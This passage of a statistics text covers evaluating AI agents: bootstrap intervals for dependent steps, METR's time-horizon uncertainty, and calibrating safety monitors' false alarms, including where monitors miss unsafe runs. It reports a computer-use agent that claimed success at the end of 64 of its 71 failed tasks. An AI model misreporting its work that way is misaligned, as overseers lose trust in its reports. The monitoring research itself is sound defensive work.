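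3. Join them end to end to make a new run of n steps.
4. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat.

A run of 5,000 steps contains 4,971 blocks of length 30, and each resample joins 167 of them, with the last one cut short. Steps keep their order inside a block, so much of the dependence between neighbours survives. With blocks of length ℓ, two steps h apart stay together with a probability of about 1 − h/ℓ, so the method gives their covariance that weight, which is the Newey-West weight with L = ℓ − 1. For an average, the two methods therefore give almost the same standard error, and Newey-West is quicker, but the block bootstrap also works for other statistics.

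The block bootstrap assumes that the run is stationary (the same probabilities apply throughout) and that steps far enough apart are nearly independent. Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but short compared with the run.

The joins between blocks can distort a statistic that compares neighbouring steps. With blocks of 8, one neighbouring pair in eight spans a join and contains two unrelated steps, so a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.53 in the resamples. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, recommends pairing each step with the one before it, then resampling blocks of these pairs. The joins don't affect a correlation between a monitor's score and the label on the same step, as long as each score stays with its label.

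### How long a block should be

Choosing ℓ involves the same trade-off as choosing L in the Newey-West formula. Short blocks make the estimated variance too small, and long ones make it noisy. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, give large-sample formulas for both errors. Let S be the sum of the covariances at all lags, positive and negative, and let G be the same sum with each covariance multiplied by its distance. When the block bootstrap estimates S,

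bias ≈ −G/ℓ and variance ≈ (4/3)S² × ℓ/n.

Squaring the bias, adding the variance and minimising the total gives the best block length:

ℓ = (3G²/2S²)^(1/3) × n^(1/3).

Under an AR(1) model, the first factor is the cube root of 6φ²/(1 − φ²)². For a run of 5,000 steps, the best block length is about 15 steps if φ = 0.3, 30 if φ = 0.6 and 88 if φ = 0.9.

The table shows the trade-off for normally distributed scores with φ = 0.6, where the true design effect is 4. The scatter is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated runs.

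| Block length | Average estimate of the design effect | Approximate scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2 |

The average falls again with blocks of 1,000 steps because the method compares each block with the run's own average, and each block supplies a fifth of the steps in that average. Blocks of 5 steps are misleading because their estimates are nearly always wrong but vary so little that they look reliable.

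Even with the best block length, the typical error in the estimated variance shrinks only with the cube root of n, so halving the error requires a run eight times as long.

The evaluator must estimate S and G from the same run. Politis and White plot the autocorrelations and find the lag m beyond which none is distinguishable from zero. They then sum the covariances up to lag 2m, with full weight up to m and declining weight after that, and put the results into the formula. Another approach is to try several block lengths on shorter stretches of the run and scale up the best one. *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap* (2014) compares general methods of this kind and stresses how much depends on the choice of block length. Bühlmann points out that analysts can't check a block length against their knowledge of the subject, because it has no practical meaning.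 It is sensible to repeat the calculation with blocks half and twice as long and report how much the interval changes.

### Blocks of random length

With fixed blocks of 30 steps, the joins always fall after steps 30, 60, 90 and so on, so the resampled run is not stationary even if the original was. *The stationary bootstrap* (Politis and Romano, 1994) removes this artefact by making the block lengths random. The resampled run starts at a random step of the original. After each step, it continues to the next original step with probability 1 − 1/ℓ and otherwise jumps to a random one, so the blocks have an average length of ℓ. The method still assumes that the original run is stationary and that the dependence between steps fades as they get further apart.

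Random block lengths reduce precision much less than statisticians long believed. Nordman (2009), in *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance*, showed that the variance is the same as with fixed blocks that do not overlap. By our calculation, this makes the scatter only about 22% larger than with overlapping blocks of the same length. Politis and White had put the method's efficiency at only 33% to 48% of that of fixed overlapping blocks. Patton, Politis and White (2009), in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*, revised the block-length algorithm to reflect Nordman's result. The original 2004 formula makes random blocks at least a fifth too short, so it is worth checking which version the software uses. Politis and White also note that results are less sensitive to a poor choice of ℓ when block lengths are random, which may justify the small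 loss of precision.

### Whole transcripts

When an evaluation has many transcripts, whole transcripts can serve as the blocks. With k transcripts, the evaluator draws k of them with replacement, includes all the steps of a transcript each time it is drawn, and recalculates the statistic. The evaluator does not need to choose a block length, and the steps within a transcript may depend on one another in any way. The method assumes only that the transcripts are independent draws from one population.

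The four equal-length transcripts from the earlier hand calculation, with unsafe shares of 1, 0, 0 and 0.2, have only 256 possible ordered resamples. The standard error over all of them is 0.206, the same as the clustered formula gives without its factor G/(G − 1). The percentile interval runs from 0 to 0.75. It stays within the possible range, unlike the earlier interval of 0.3 ± 0.76, but it is too narrow, so the bootstrap also needs a correction when there are few clusters.

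Suppose the 200 flags in the running example fall in four transcripts that are unsafe throughout. Resampling transcripts gives an interval of 0.5% to 4.0%. If all four transcripts come from the same task, resampling transcripts still gives that interval, but resampling whole tasks gives 0% to 6%. The lower end is 0% because about 36% of the resamples leave out the task with the flags. The bootstrap also cannot reveal unsafe behavior that is missing from the data. If no transcript contains a flag, every resample has a rate of zero, so the upper end of the interval is zero too.

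### One run of 5,000 steps or 200 short runs

Suppose that an agent's unsafe rate is 2%, that 10% of the variance in the flags lies between runs, and that the variation within runs has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6. An institute can run 5,000 steps, either as one long task or as 200 different tasks of 25 steps each.

If the long run has an unsafe rate of 2%, a good block bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points and an interval of about 1.3% to 2.7%. Both describe the agent's tendency during that run. Unsafe rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, because most runs are nearly clean and a few are very unsafe. Neither a block bootstrap of one run, with any block length, nor a Newey-West standard error can measure this variation.

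With 200 short runs, resampling whole transcripts gives a standard error of about 0.48 percentage points and an interval of 1.1% to 2.9%. This interval is wider than the one from the long run, but it applies to new runs on new tasks. The 200 runs estimate the agent's general rate about nine times as precisely as the long run does.

Resampling blocks of 5 steps within the short runs would make the standard error about 30% too small, because it would treat blocks from the same run as independent even though all 25 steps share a level. The single long run is the better design only when the question is about that run, or about behaviour that appears only after thousands of steps.

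### When the risk changes during a run

A trend violates the assumption of stationarity. Suppose the chance of an unsafe act rises steadily from 0% to 4% over the 5,000 steps and the flags are otherwise independent. The block bootstrap can put a block from the end of the run at the beginning, so its resamples have no trend. Some resamples contain more late blocks than others, and the method treats this variation as sampling noise. The correct standard error of the run's average is 0.20 percentage points. Blocks of 30 steps give about 0.22 and blocks of 500 give about 0.4, so the estimate doesn't level off as the blocks get longer. An automatic rule is likely to choose long blocks, because a trend looks like dependence that hardly fades.

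The more serious problem is that the average is no longer a useful forecast. With blocks of 30, the interval is about 1.6% to 2.4%, but the agent's unsafe rate at the end of the run is 4%. If the risk changes slowly and at random, the interval is too narrow instead of too wide, because the risk could change differently in another run, and blocks that are short compared with the time these changes take don't capture that variation.

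Politis describes several remedies. If conditions change slowly, a local block bootstrap fills each position only with blocks from nearby positions, which preserves the trend. If the run has a regular cycle, as when an agent handles 100 emails a day, the block length should be a multiple of the cycle's length, and every block should start at the same point in the cycle. For a series that wanders without returning to a fixed level, one can resample the changes from step to step and add them up again. This suits a cumulative score better than a series of yes/no flags.

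Resampling whole transcripts accounts for trends, because each transcript keeps its own early and late steps. But it also preserves associations that exist only because two quantities change over the course of a conversation. In Schessl's chatbot corpus, one metric measured the change in a quantity computed over a window of 20 turns. While the window was filling up, 2,719 of 2,723 changes were positive, and the manipulation label was about half as common as in later turns (15.5% against 29.6%). The correlation between metric and label was −0.127 over all turns and was significant under the whole-conversation bootstrap. When Schessl used only turns with full windows, it was 0.008. The bootstrap result was correct in that the association would recur in new conversations, but the association came from how the metric was built and was not evidence about manipulation.

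### Simulations with a known answer

Real data can't show which method is right, because nobody knows the true association. Schessl therefore simulated data sets with the same number of conversations, conversation lengths and share of manipulative turns as the real corpus. In 60 settings, the metric and the label were independent, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected independence 5% of the time. The settings combined lag-1 autocorrelations from 0 to 0.95 for the metric with values from 0 to 0.97 for the label, under two mechanisms for generating the labels. Each setting had 5,000 data sets, and each bootstrap used 2,000 resamples.

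| Method | Share of true hypotheses rejected |
|---|---|
| Pooled test | 0.047 to 0.706 |
| Bartlett's formula alone | up to 0.520 |
| Whole-conversation bootstrap | 0.047 to 0.063 |
| Clustered standard errors | 0.046 to 0.064 |
| Larger of the p-values from Bartlett's formula and the bootstrap | 0.042 to 0.062 |

The pooled test was accurate whenever either series was independent from turn to turn, with rejection rates of 0.047 to 0.057. It became less accurate as both series became more persistent, and it rejected up to 20% of true null hypotheses when the label autocorrelation was 0.35, close to the real value. Bartlett's formula failed under strong dependence, partly because autocorrelations estimated from short conversations are too low.

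The bootstrap and the clustered standard errors did equally well, so an evaluator who already has a clustered formula gains little by resampling. The simulation was a favourable test for both methods because it made conversations independent of one another, whereas in the real corpus four users produced all the conversations. When Schessl resampled users instead of conversations, 15 of the 35 associations that had stayed significant no longer were, and six others became significant. With only four users this is a rough check, but it shows how much the results depend on the unit being resampled.

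The simulated conversations also lacked the lasting differences in level found in the real ones. Such differences tend to make pooled tests worse, so the pooled error rates in the table may be too low for data like the real conversations.

### Taking the larger of two p-values

Schessl calls an association significant only if both Bartlett's formula and the bootstrap give a p-value below 0.05. This rule is valid if at least one of the methods is, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which. If the bootstrap is valid, for example, it gives a p-value below 0.05 for at most 5% of true null hypotheses, and the combined rule can reject only a subset of those, however badly the formula performs. If both methods reject slightly too often, the combined rule can too, which is why its highest rejection rate is 0.062, above the intended 0.05.

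The rule misses some real associations. When Schessl simulated a true correlation of 0.20, the rule missed it once in 24,000 data sets. For a correlation of 0.10, it found the association at least 95% of the time in 10 of 12 settings, but only 78% of the time in the worst one. For a correlation of 0.05, the detection rate ranged from 100% down to 28%. In the setting where the rule detected 28%, the pooled test detected 83%, but it also rejected 61% of true null hypotheses when the dependence was equally strong, so its positive results there were weak evidence of an association.

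Most of this loss probably comes from the dependence itself, because strongly dependent turns contain less information under any valid method. In the full corpus, the formula did not reject any association that had passed both the pooled screen and the bootstrap. In smaller hold-out samples, a stricter form of the formula, which assumes a label autocorrelation of 1, rejected 12 and 14 associations that had passed the bootstrap. Requiring both methods to agree therefore loses few associations when there are many transcripts, but can lose many more when there are few.

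The number of resamples also affects how precise the p-value is. Schessl's bootstrap p-value is 2(b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of resamples and b is the number in which the correlation has the opposite sign to the observed one. Two of the metrics differed only in sign and scale, so their p-values should have been identical. With 2,000 resamples they were 0.131 and 0.115, and with 19,999 they were 0.118 and 0.116.

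With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too large for a study with many tests. To limit the share of false discoveries, Schessl used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which compares the k-th smallest of 113 p-values with 0.05 × k/113. This threshold is 0.00044 for k = 1 and first exceeds 0.001 at k = 3, so the procedure could report three or more discoveries but not one or two. In 87 simulated studies with exactly one true association, it detected that association once. With 19,999 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is low enough for a single discovery.

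### Changing only the resampling unit

Schessl used AnnoMI, the collection of counselling demonstrations annotated by experts, to compare resampling single utterances with resampling whole source videos. Schessl correlated eight simple measures of utterance length and vocabulary with three labels, such as whether a client was talking in favour of change, and calculated an interval with each method for each of the 24 pairs. Both methods used the same data, correlation and number of resamples (19,999).

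The video-level interval was wider in 23 of the 24 pairs. The median ratio of widths was 1.725, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3. The ratios ranged from 0.989 to 4.005, depending on how the measure was built.

| Measure | Pairs | Width by video ÷ width by utterance |
|---|---|---|
| First difference | 3 | 0.989 to 1.347 |
| Length and vocabulary of each utterance | 6 | 1.323 to 1.862 |
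| Rolling, smoothed and cumulative averages | 12 | 1.415 to 2.680 |
| Cumulative sum | 3 | 1.776 to 4.005 |

The ratio is largest for the correlation of 0.114 between talk of change and the cumulative length of a client's utterances. Resampling utterances gives an interval of 0.082 to 0.145, which seems to establish a positive association. Resampling videos gives −0.033 to 0.221, which includes zero. In all, 22 of the utterance-level intervals exclude zero, compared with 17 of the video-level ones.

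Unlike the simulations, this comparison cannot show whether the video-level intervals have the right coverage. They may still be too narrow, because the same people may appear in more than one video. But no judge model was involved, so the widening cannot be caused by a judge whose input includes its own earlier verdicts.

### Families, tasks and runs

Some evaluations have several levels at which results can resemble each other. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. Its test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each system usually attempts each task eight times. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

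1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families get less weight.

METR uses a nested bootstrap to compute the interval. It draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. For each resample, it recalculates the weights and refits the curve to get a time horizon. The interval is the middle 95% of these time horizons. The method assumes that families are independent draws from a wider population, that the tasks in a family are draws from that family, and that attempts at the same task are independent given the task.

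Resampling whole families with their contents intact would already account for all three levels, because a family's results include the noise of its tasks and attempts. Resampling inside the families adds some of that noise a second time. In the running example, with its assumed variance shares, resampling tasks and then transcripts would make the standard error about 15% larger than resampling whole tasks. This errs on the side of caution. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed list of tasks should keep every task and resample only the attempts.

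The resulting intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Treating all the attempts as independent would have hidden most of this uncertainty, which comes mainly from the choice of tasks. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. To get this added precision, an evaluator has to use the same resampled tasks for both models and compute the ratio of their time horizons in each resample. METR's standard intervals do not use this pairing, because METR bootstraps each model separately.

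A bootstrap repeats the analysis on different data, so it cannot detect errors that every repetition shares. METR examined several such errors when Claude Opus 4.6 was its best performer.

The estimated time horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve and raise the estimate. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Reasonable alternative curves lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

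The bootstrap also treats every task length as exact, although the lengths come from timing people or from researchers' estimates, and both are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length and that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably too high on the whole, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

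METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty term that made the curves too flat. Fixing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The intervals had not revealed the error because every resample was fitted with the same procedure.

METR points out that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its intervals, and it still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. This suggests that the intervals are wide enough, but they may be centered too high for the strongest models. Most of these corrections lower those models' time horizons, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not make the corrections cancel out.

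## False alarms in monitors that score every step

A monitor scores each step while the agent is still running, whereas the methods so far estimate a rate after an evaluation has ended. The monitor raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold, and the alarm may pause the agent, call a person or end the run. A single false alarm can interrupt an hour of harmless work, so a developer needs to know how many harmless transcripts will contain at least one false alarm.

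The per-transcript false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts in which the monitor flags at least one step. The per-step false-positive rate does not determine it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if a monitor flags a share p of harmless steps and every transcript has n steps, the per-transcript rate can lie anywhere from p to the smaller of np and 100%.

### The same 1% with different dependence

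Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless steps and harmless runs last 50 steps. If the flags are independent, a harmless transcript has no flag with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of harmless transcripts get an alarm. Whether or not the flags are independent, this share can be at most 50 × 1% = 50%, the union bound. A monitor reaches the bound if it never flags more than one step in the same transcript.

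In practice, flags tend to come in bunches, because an unusual but harmless job, such as editing a configuration file, can take several steps. A simple model of this is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a flag depends only on whether the monitor flagged the previous step. With an overall rate of 1% and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6, the chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604 after a flag and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 otherwise. The probability that a 50-step transcript has no flags is 0.99 for the first step times 0.996⁴⁹ for the rest, or 81%. About 19% of harmless transcripts therefore get an alarm, about half as many as under independence. A bunch lasts 1/(1 − 0.604), or about 2.5 steps, on average.

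The table lists other ways the same 1% can arise. The last column gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the per-step rate estimated from 200 transcripts of 50 steps each.

| How the flags fall | Any alarm in 10 steps | In 50 steps | In 200 steps | Standard error of the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As evenly as possible | 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Independently | 10% | 39% | 87% | 0.10 |
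| In bunches (Markov chain, 0.6) | 5% | 19% | 55% | 0.20 |
| A tenth of transcripts have a 10% rate, the rest none | 7% | 10% | 10% | 0.23 |
| A hundredth of transcripts are flagged throughout | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.70 |

Suppose a monitor has an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% per step and each run has 50 steps. Positive dependence between steps concentrates the same number of false alarms in fewer runs. This lowers the chance that a run has any false alarm, but it also makes the estimated per-step rate less certain. A developer who assumes independence will usually expect too many interrupted runs and be too confident in the 1% estimate.

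The simplest remedy is to count flagged transcripts instead of flagged steps, which requires no model of the steps. If 37 of 200 independent harmless transcripts contain a flag, the per-transcript rate is 18.5%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The developer must still choose a unit that reflects the burden false alarms place on people. Gao uses test cases in which an agent attempts the same task ten times, and counts a false alarm if any safe attempt triggers one. If each safe attempt independently has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, 40% of cases with ten safe attempts will count as false alarms.

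Real monitors differ widely on this measure. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares language models that check written reasoning one step at a time and reject the whole text if they flag any step. The models wrongly rejected between 3.3% (Claude Fable 5) and 82.2% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) of sound texts.

A third figure, the share of alarms that are false, depends on how common unsafe transcripts are. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors fell on safe transcripts. If 5% of transcripts were unsafe, a monitor with a 5% per-transcript false-alarm rate that catches 80% of unsafe transcripts would be in that range, with 54% of its alarms false. If only 1% were unsafe, 86% of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

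### The extremal index

The extremal index, θ, is a general measure of how alarms bunch. It comes from the statistics of rare extremes such as floods. For a long series with constant probabilities, in which dependence fades with distance, the chance of no alarm in n steps is approximately

(1 − p)^(nθ).

θ is 1 when flags are independent and gets closer to 0 as they bunch more heavily. The average number of flags in a bunch is about 1/θ. In the Markov chain above, θ is about 0.4, so the chance of a false alarm in 50 steps is roughly the same as in 20 independent ones. The formula puts this chance at 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%, close to the exact 18.7%.

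This effective number of steps differs from the effective sample size for an average, which is only about 13 here. Putting 13 into the alarm formula would predict alarms in 12% of transcripts, which is too few.

Dividing the number of bunches by the number of flags gives a rough estimate of θ. In 200 transcripts, the Markov chain would produce about 100 flags in about 41 bunches. The estimate applies only to the threshold in use, because bunching can change as the threshold rises. If the scores follow a normally distributed AR(1) series with φ = 0.6 and the monitor flags the top 1%, only 19% of flags are followed directly by another, compared with 60% in the Markov chain. As the threshold rises further, the bunching in such a series eventually disappears. The autocorrelation of the scores is therefore a poor guide to how much the flags bunch.

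The formula also fails when transcripts differ in their underlying alarm rate. In the fourth row of the table, 10% of transcripts get an alarm within 50 steps, which corresponds to θ = 0.21. With that value, the formula predicts alarms in 65% of 500-step transcripts. The true figure is still 10%, because the other 90% never trigger the monitor.

### Calibrating on the largest score

Developers can avoid modelling the dependence between steps by calibrating the alarm threshold on whole transcripts. A monitor raises at least one alarm in a transcript if and only if the transcript's highest score exceeds the threshold, so calibration needs only that score from each transcript.

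1. Collect n harmless transcripts that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Score every step and keep only the largest score of each transcript.
3. Sort these n values from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of α, take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In deployment, raise an alarm at the first step whose score exceeds the threshold.

With 19 harmless transcripts and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19. The guarantee assumes that these transcripts and the next harmless one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely, as with random draws from one population. Each transcript is then equally likely to contain the highest score of all 20, so the next one exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1/20.

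The argument only requires comparing one number per transcript, so the steps within a transcript can depend on one another in any way. The sample size is therefore the number of transcripts, and nineteen runs of 5,000 steps support no lower target false-alarm rate than nineteen runs of 18 steps.

The traditional alternative divides the allowed false-positive rate equally among the steps. For 18 steps and a 5% target, each step gets its own threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.05/18, or 0.28%, and the union bound keeps the rate for the whole transcript to at most 5%. Estimating each threshold takes at least 18/0.05 − 1 = 359 calibration transcripts, instead of the 19 needed for a single threshold at 5%. Runs of 50 steps would need 999.

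Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared the two methods on an image generator that builds each picture in 18 steps. Their monitor tried to detect early when the generator was about to copy a training image. They tested two scores with 383 calibration transcripts and a 5% target for false alarms. Splitting the budget across steps gave false-alarm rates of 2.1% and 1.7%, because scores at nearby steps were strongly dependent and their false alarms overlapped. Calibrating on the largest score in each transcript gave 4.4% and 5.0%. Both methods caught over 99% of the copies, but the second generally raised the alarm earlier. An image generator is a much simpler system than an agent, since every run has the same length and the researchers could draw thousands of independent runs.

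The advantage of splitting the budget is that each step can have its own threshold. If harmless scores rise steadily during a run, late steps determine a common threshold, and early misbehaviour must be extreme to reach it. A developer can fix this by subtracting the usual score for each step number, estimated from separate transcripts, and then calibrating on the largest adjusted score.

The guarantee from 19 transcripts holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a threshold that is too low. If the scores have no ties, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. A stronger guarantee requires the rate to be below 5% with 95% confidence. This takes at least 59 transcripts, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. With 200 transcripts, the threshold would be the fifth largest value under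 the stronger guarantee and the tenth largest under the weaker one.

A monitor can satisfy either guarantee without catching anything. Gao tested a monitor that reads a language model's internal activations. It ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Coarse scores cause a similar problem. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts partial transcripts into risk states and warns of failure. With false alarms limited to 10%, 25 of its 48 trained versions never raised an alarm on any test transcript. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that raising an alarm for that state alone would have exceeded the limit.

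### E-valuator

A monitor that uses only the highest score ignores the other steps, but four moderately suspicious steps in a row may be stronger evidence than one very suspicious step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores into a running measure of evidence. The scores come from a verifier, a model that estimates at each step how likely the run is to succeed. The method aims to stop failing runs early, so a false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded. The same mathematics applies to detecting harmful runs, where a false alarm means flagging a harmless one.

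The running measure is a likelihood ratio. After t steps it is

Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in failing runs) / (probability of the scores so far in successful runs).

Suppose each step's score is either low or high, independently of the others, and low scores make up 50% of the steps in failing runs and 20% in successful ones. The likelihood ratio of failure to success starts at 1. Each low score multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each high score by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so four low scores in a row bring it to 39. With real scores, the probabilities are for the whole history of scores, so the ratio accounts for dependence between steps.

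In a successful run, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A low score comes 20% of the time and a high one 80%, so the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. By Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, a gambler who starts with 1, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

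An alarm at M = 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the run lasts. This guarantee is called anytime-valid, and guarantees of this kind also help when evaluators inspect an evaluation's results repeatedly. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) applies the same standard to monitors in general: the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a set limit.

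Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so E-valuator estimates their ratio. It trains a separate classifier for each step number to predict success from the scores so far. If the classifier gives a run a 25% chance of success and 80% of all runs succeed, the odds of failure have risen from 0.25 to 3, and the estimated ratio is 12. An estimated ratio need not behave like a fair game, so Ville's threshold of 20 may no longer control the false alarm rate. To address this, Sadhuka and colleagues set aside half of the calibration data, record the largest estimated ratio in each successful run, and use these values to set the threshold.

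The minimum is again 59 successful transcripts for a 5% rate with 95% confidence, and failed runs do not count towards it. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues also wanted the average rate to stay below the target, so they used nine-tenths of the target as the limit and the remaining tenth as the chance of exceeding that limit. For a 5% target, this raises the minimum to 116.

In tests on six sets of mathematics problems and questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4, E-valuator kept the average false-alarm rate below the target on every set. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, at a target of 40%. That target is far too high for most uses, but it makes the differences between the methods easy to see.

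| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Most suspicious score, calibrated on whole transcripts | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A verifier can raise many false alarms even when its probabilities are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a verifier assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the other 1%, and both figures are right. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded. The false-alarm rate depends on how scores are distributed among successful runs, which accurate probabilities alone do not reveal.

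### Is the likelihood ratio worth the trouble?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether a single calibrated threshold on the raw score would work as well as E-valuator. They tried two versions of the threshold, one that keeps the false-alarm rate below the target on average and one that keeps it below the target with high confidence. They compared both with E-valuator on mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful text, one of which contains conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers.

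The simple thresholds met their false alarm targets everywhere. On mathematics, their high-confidence version caught about as many failures as E-valuator with a calibrated threshold. E-valuator caught the most unsafe cases in the conversations, while the simple thresholds caught the most in the other collection. E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded its false alarm targets of 5% and 10% on answers from Mistral-7B, an older model that solved only 26% of the problems.

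This seems to contradict the HotpotQA results, where calibrating the verifier's raw score caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. The quality of the scores may explain much of the difference. The HotpotQA verifier was an older Claude model that stated a probability after each step, and its scores separated success from failure only modestly. Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to check mathematical steps. When a single score is informative, modeling the whole history adds less. Replacing that checker with the answering model's own confidence in its words reduced detection from over 90% to about 50% at a target of 30%. This effect was larger than most of the differences between alarm rules.

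The two papers' findings on speed also conflict. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator generally stopped failing runs earlier than the alternatives. On one mathematics benchmark, at a 30% target, it took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Schirmer and colleagues found that their simple thresholds detected failures earlier, typically about halfway through.

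Both can be right, because they measured different things. Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over detected failures, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues counted the steps of all failing runs. Suppose monitor A catches 50 of 100 failures halfway through the run. Monitor B catches the same 50 at the same point and another 30 at 90% of the way through. Among detected failures, A's average is 50% of the run and B's is 65%, so A seems faster. Over all 100 failures, with undetected ones counted as running to the end, A's average is 75% and B's is 72%. B is the better monitor, but it scores worse on the first measure because it catches difficult cases late.

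For most developers, the single threshold is a sensible starting point. It needs no classifier for each step, and the same procedure can limit missed detections if the developer calibrates it on unsafe transcripts instead. E-valuator becomes more attractive when individual scores are weak and the developer has a few hundred labelled runs for training and calibration.

### Monitors that accumulate evidence

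Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard, are a harder test. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran one on 361 desktop tasks. The agent solved 290 and failed 71, and it reported success at the end of 64 of the failures. The paper's monitor uses signs such as repeated actions, growing output, and phrases like "try again" in the agent's reasoning.

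CURA combines these signs into a step score Sₜ and accumulates them:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

W rises while steps look worse than usual and falls back towards zero when they look normal, so it is strongly autocorrelated by construction. A threshold calibrated on single steps would be hard to interpret, but calibrating it on whole successful runs works as usual.

With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, CURA caught 42.3% of the failed runs, a median of 31 steps before the run ended, and flagged 6.6% of the successful runs. Those same successful runs had been used to set the threshold, so the researchers repeated the exercise 200 times with separate runs for fitting, calibrating and testing. On average, CURA then caught 41% of the failed runs and flagged 5.6% of unseen successful runs. The false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% the guarantee allows.

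A much simpler alarm, which goes off when a run reaches 40 steps, caught 34% of the failures with a similar false-alarm rate. Much of what CURA detects is therefore the length of failing runs. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, but none of the five failures on document and media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and report success.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows a problem that arises when a monitor's decisions affect its later scores. The paper presents a monitor for agents that schedule industrial maintenance. The agents rely on predictions of a machine's remaining life, each made from a short window of sensor readings. The monitor compares each prediction with earlier ones for the same machine and sends suspicious predictions to a person. The target concerns the share of a healthy record's windows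 that the monitor flags, which is a per-step quantity, but the paper calibrates the monitor in two ways.

In simulated fleets observed until the machines failed, calibrating on single windows gave an average false alarm rate of 9.8%, against a target of 5%. Calibrating on whole machine histories gave 3.3%. Single-window calibration sets the threshold as if the monitor had accepted every earlier window. In use, a rejected window does not enter the history, so the monitor compares the next window with outdated predictions and is more likely to reject it too, which means one false alarm can lead to several in a row. When the simulated histories instead ended at a random point before failure, the false alarm rate with single-window calibration stayed below 5% on average.

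The same feedback can occur with agents whenever an alarm changes what happens next, for instance by adding a warning to the agent's input. Whole-transcript calibration accounts for this only if the developer runs the complete monitor, including its responses to alarms, on the calibration transcripts. In the same simulations, the higher threshold increased the share of healthy windows in which a hidden attacker could trigger needless maintenance from 7.6% to 12.3%.

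### Testing the assumptions

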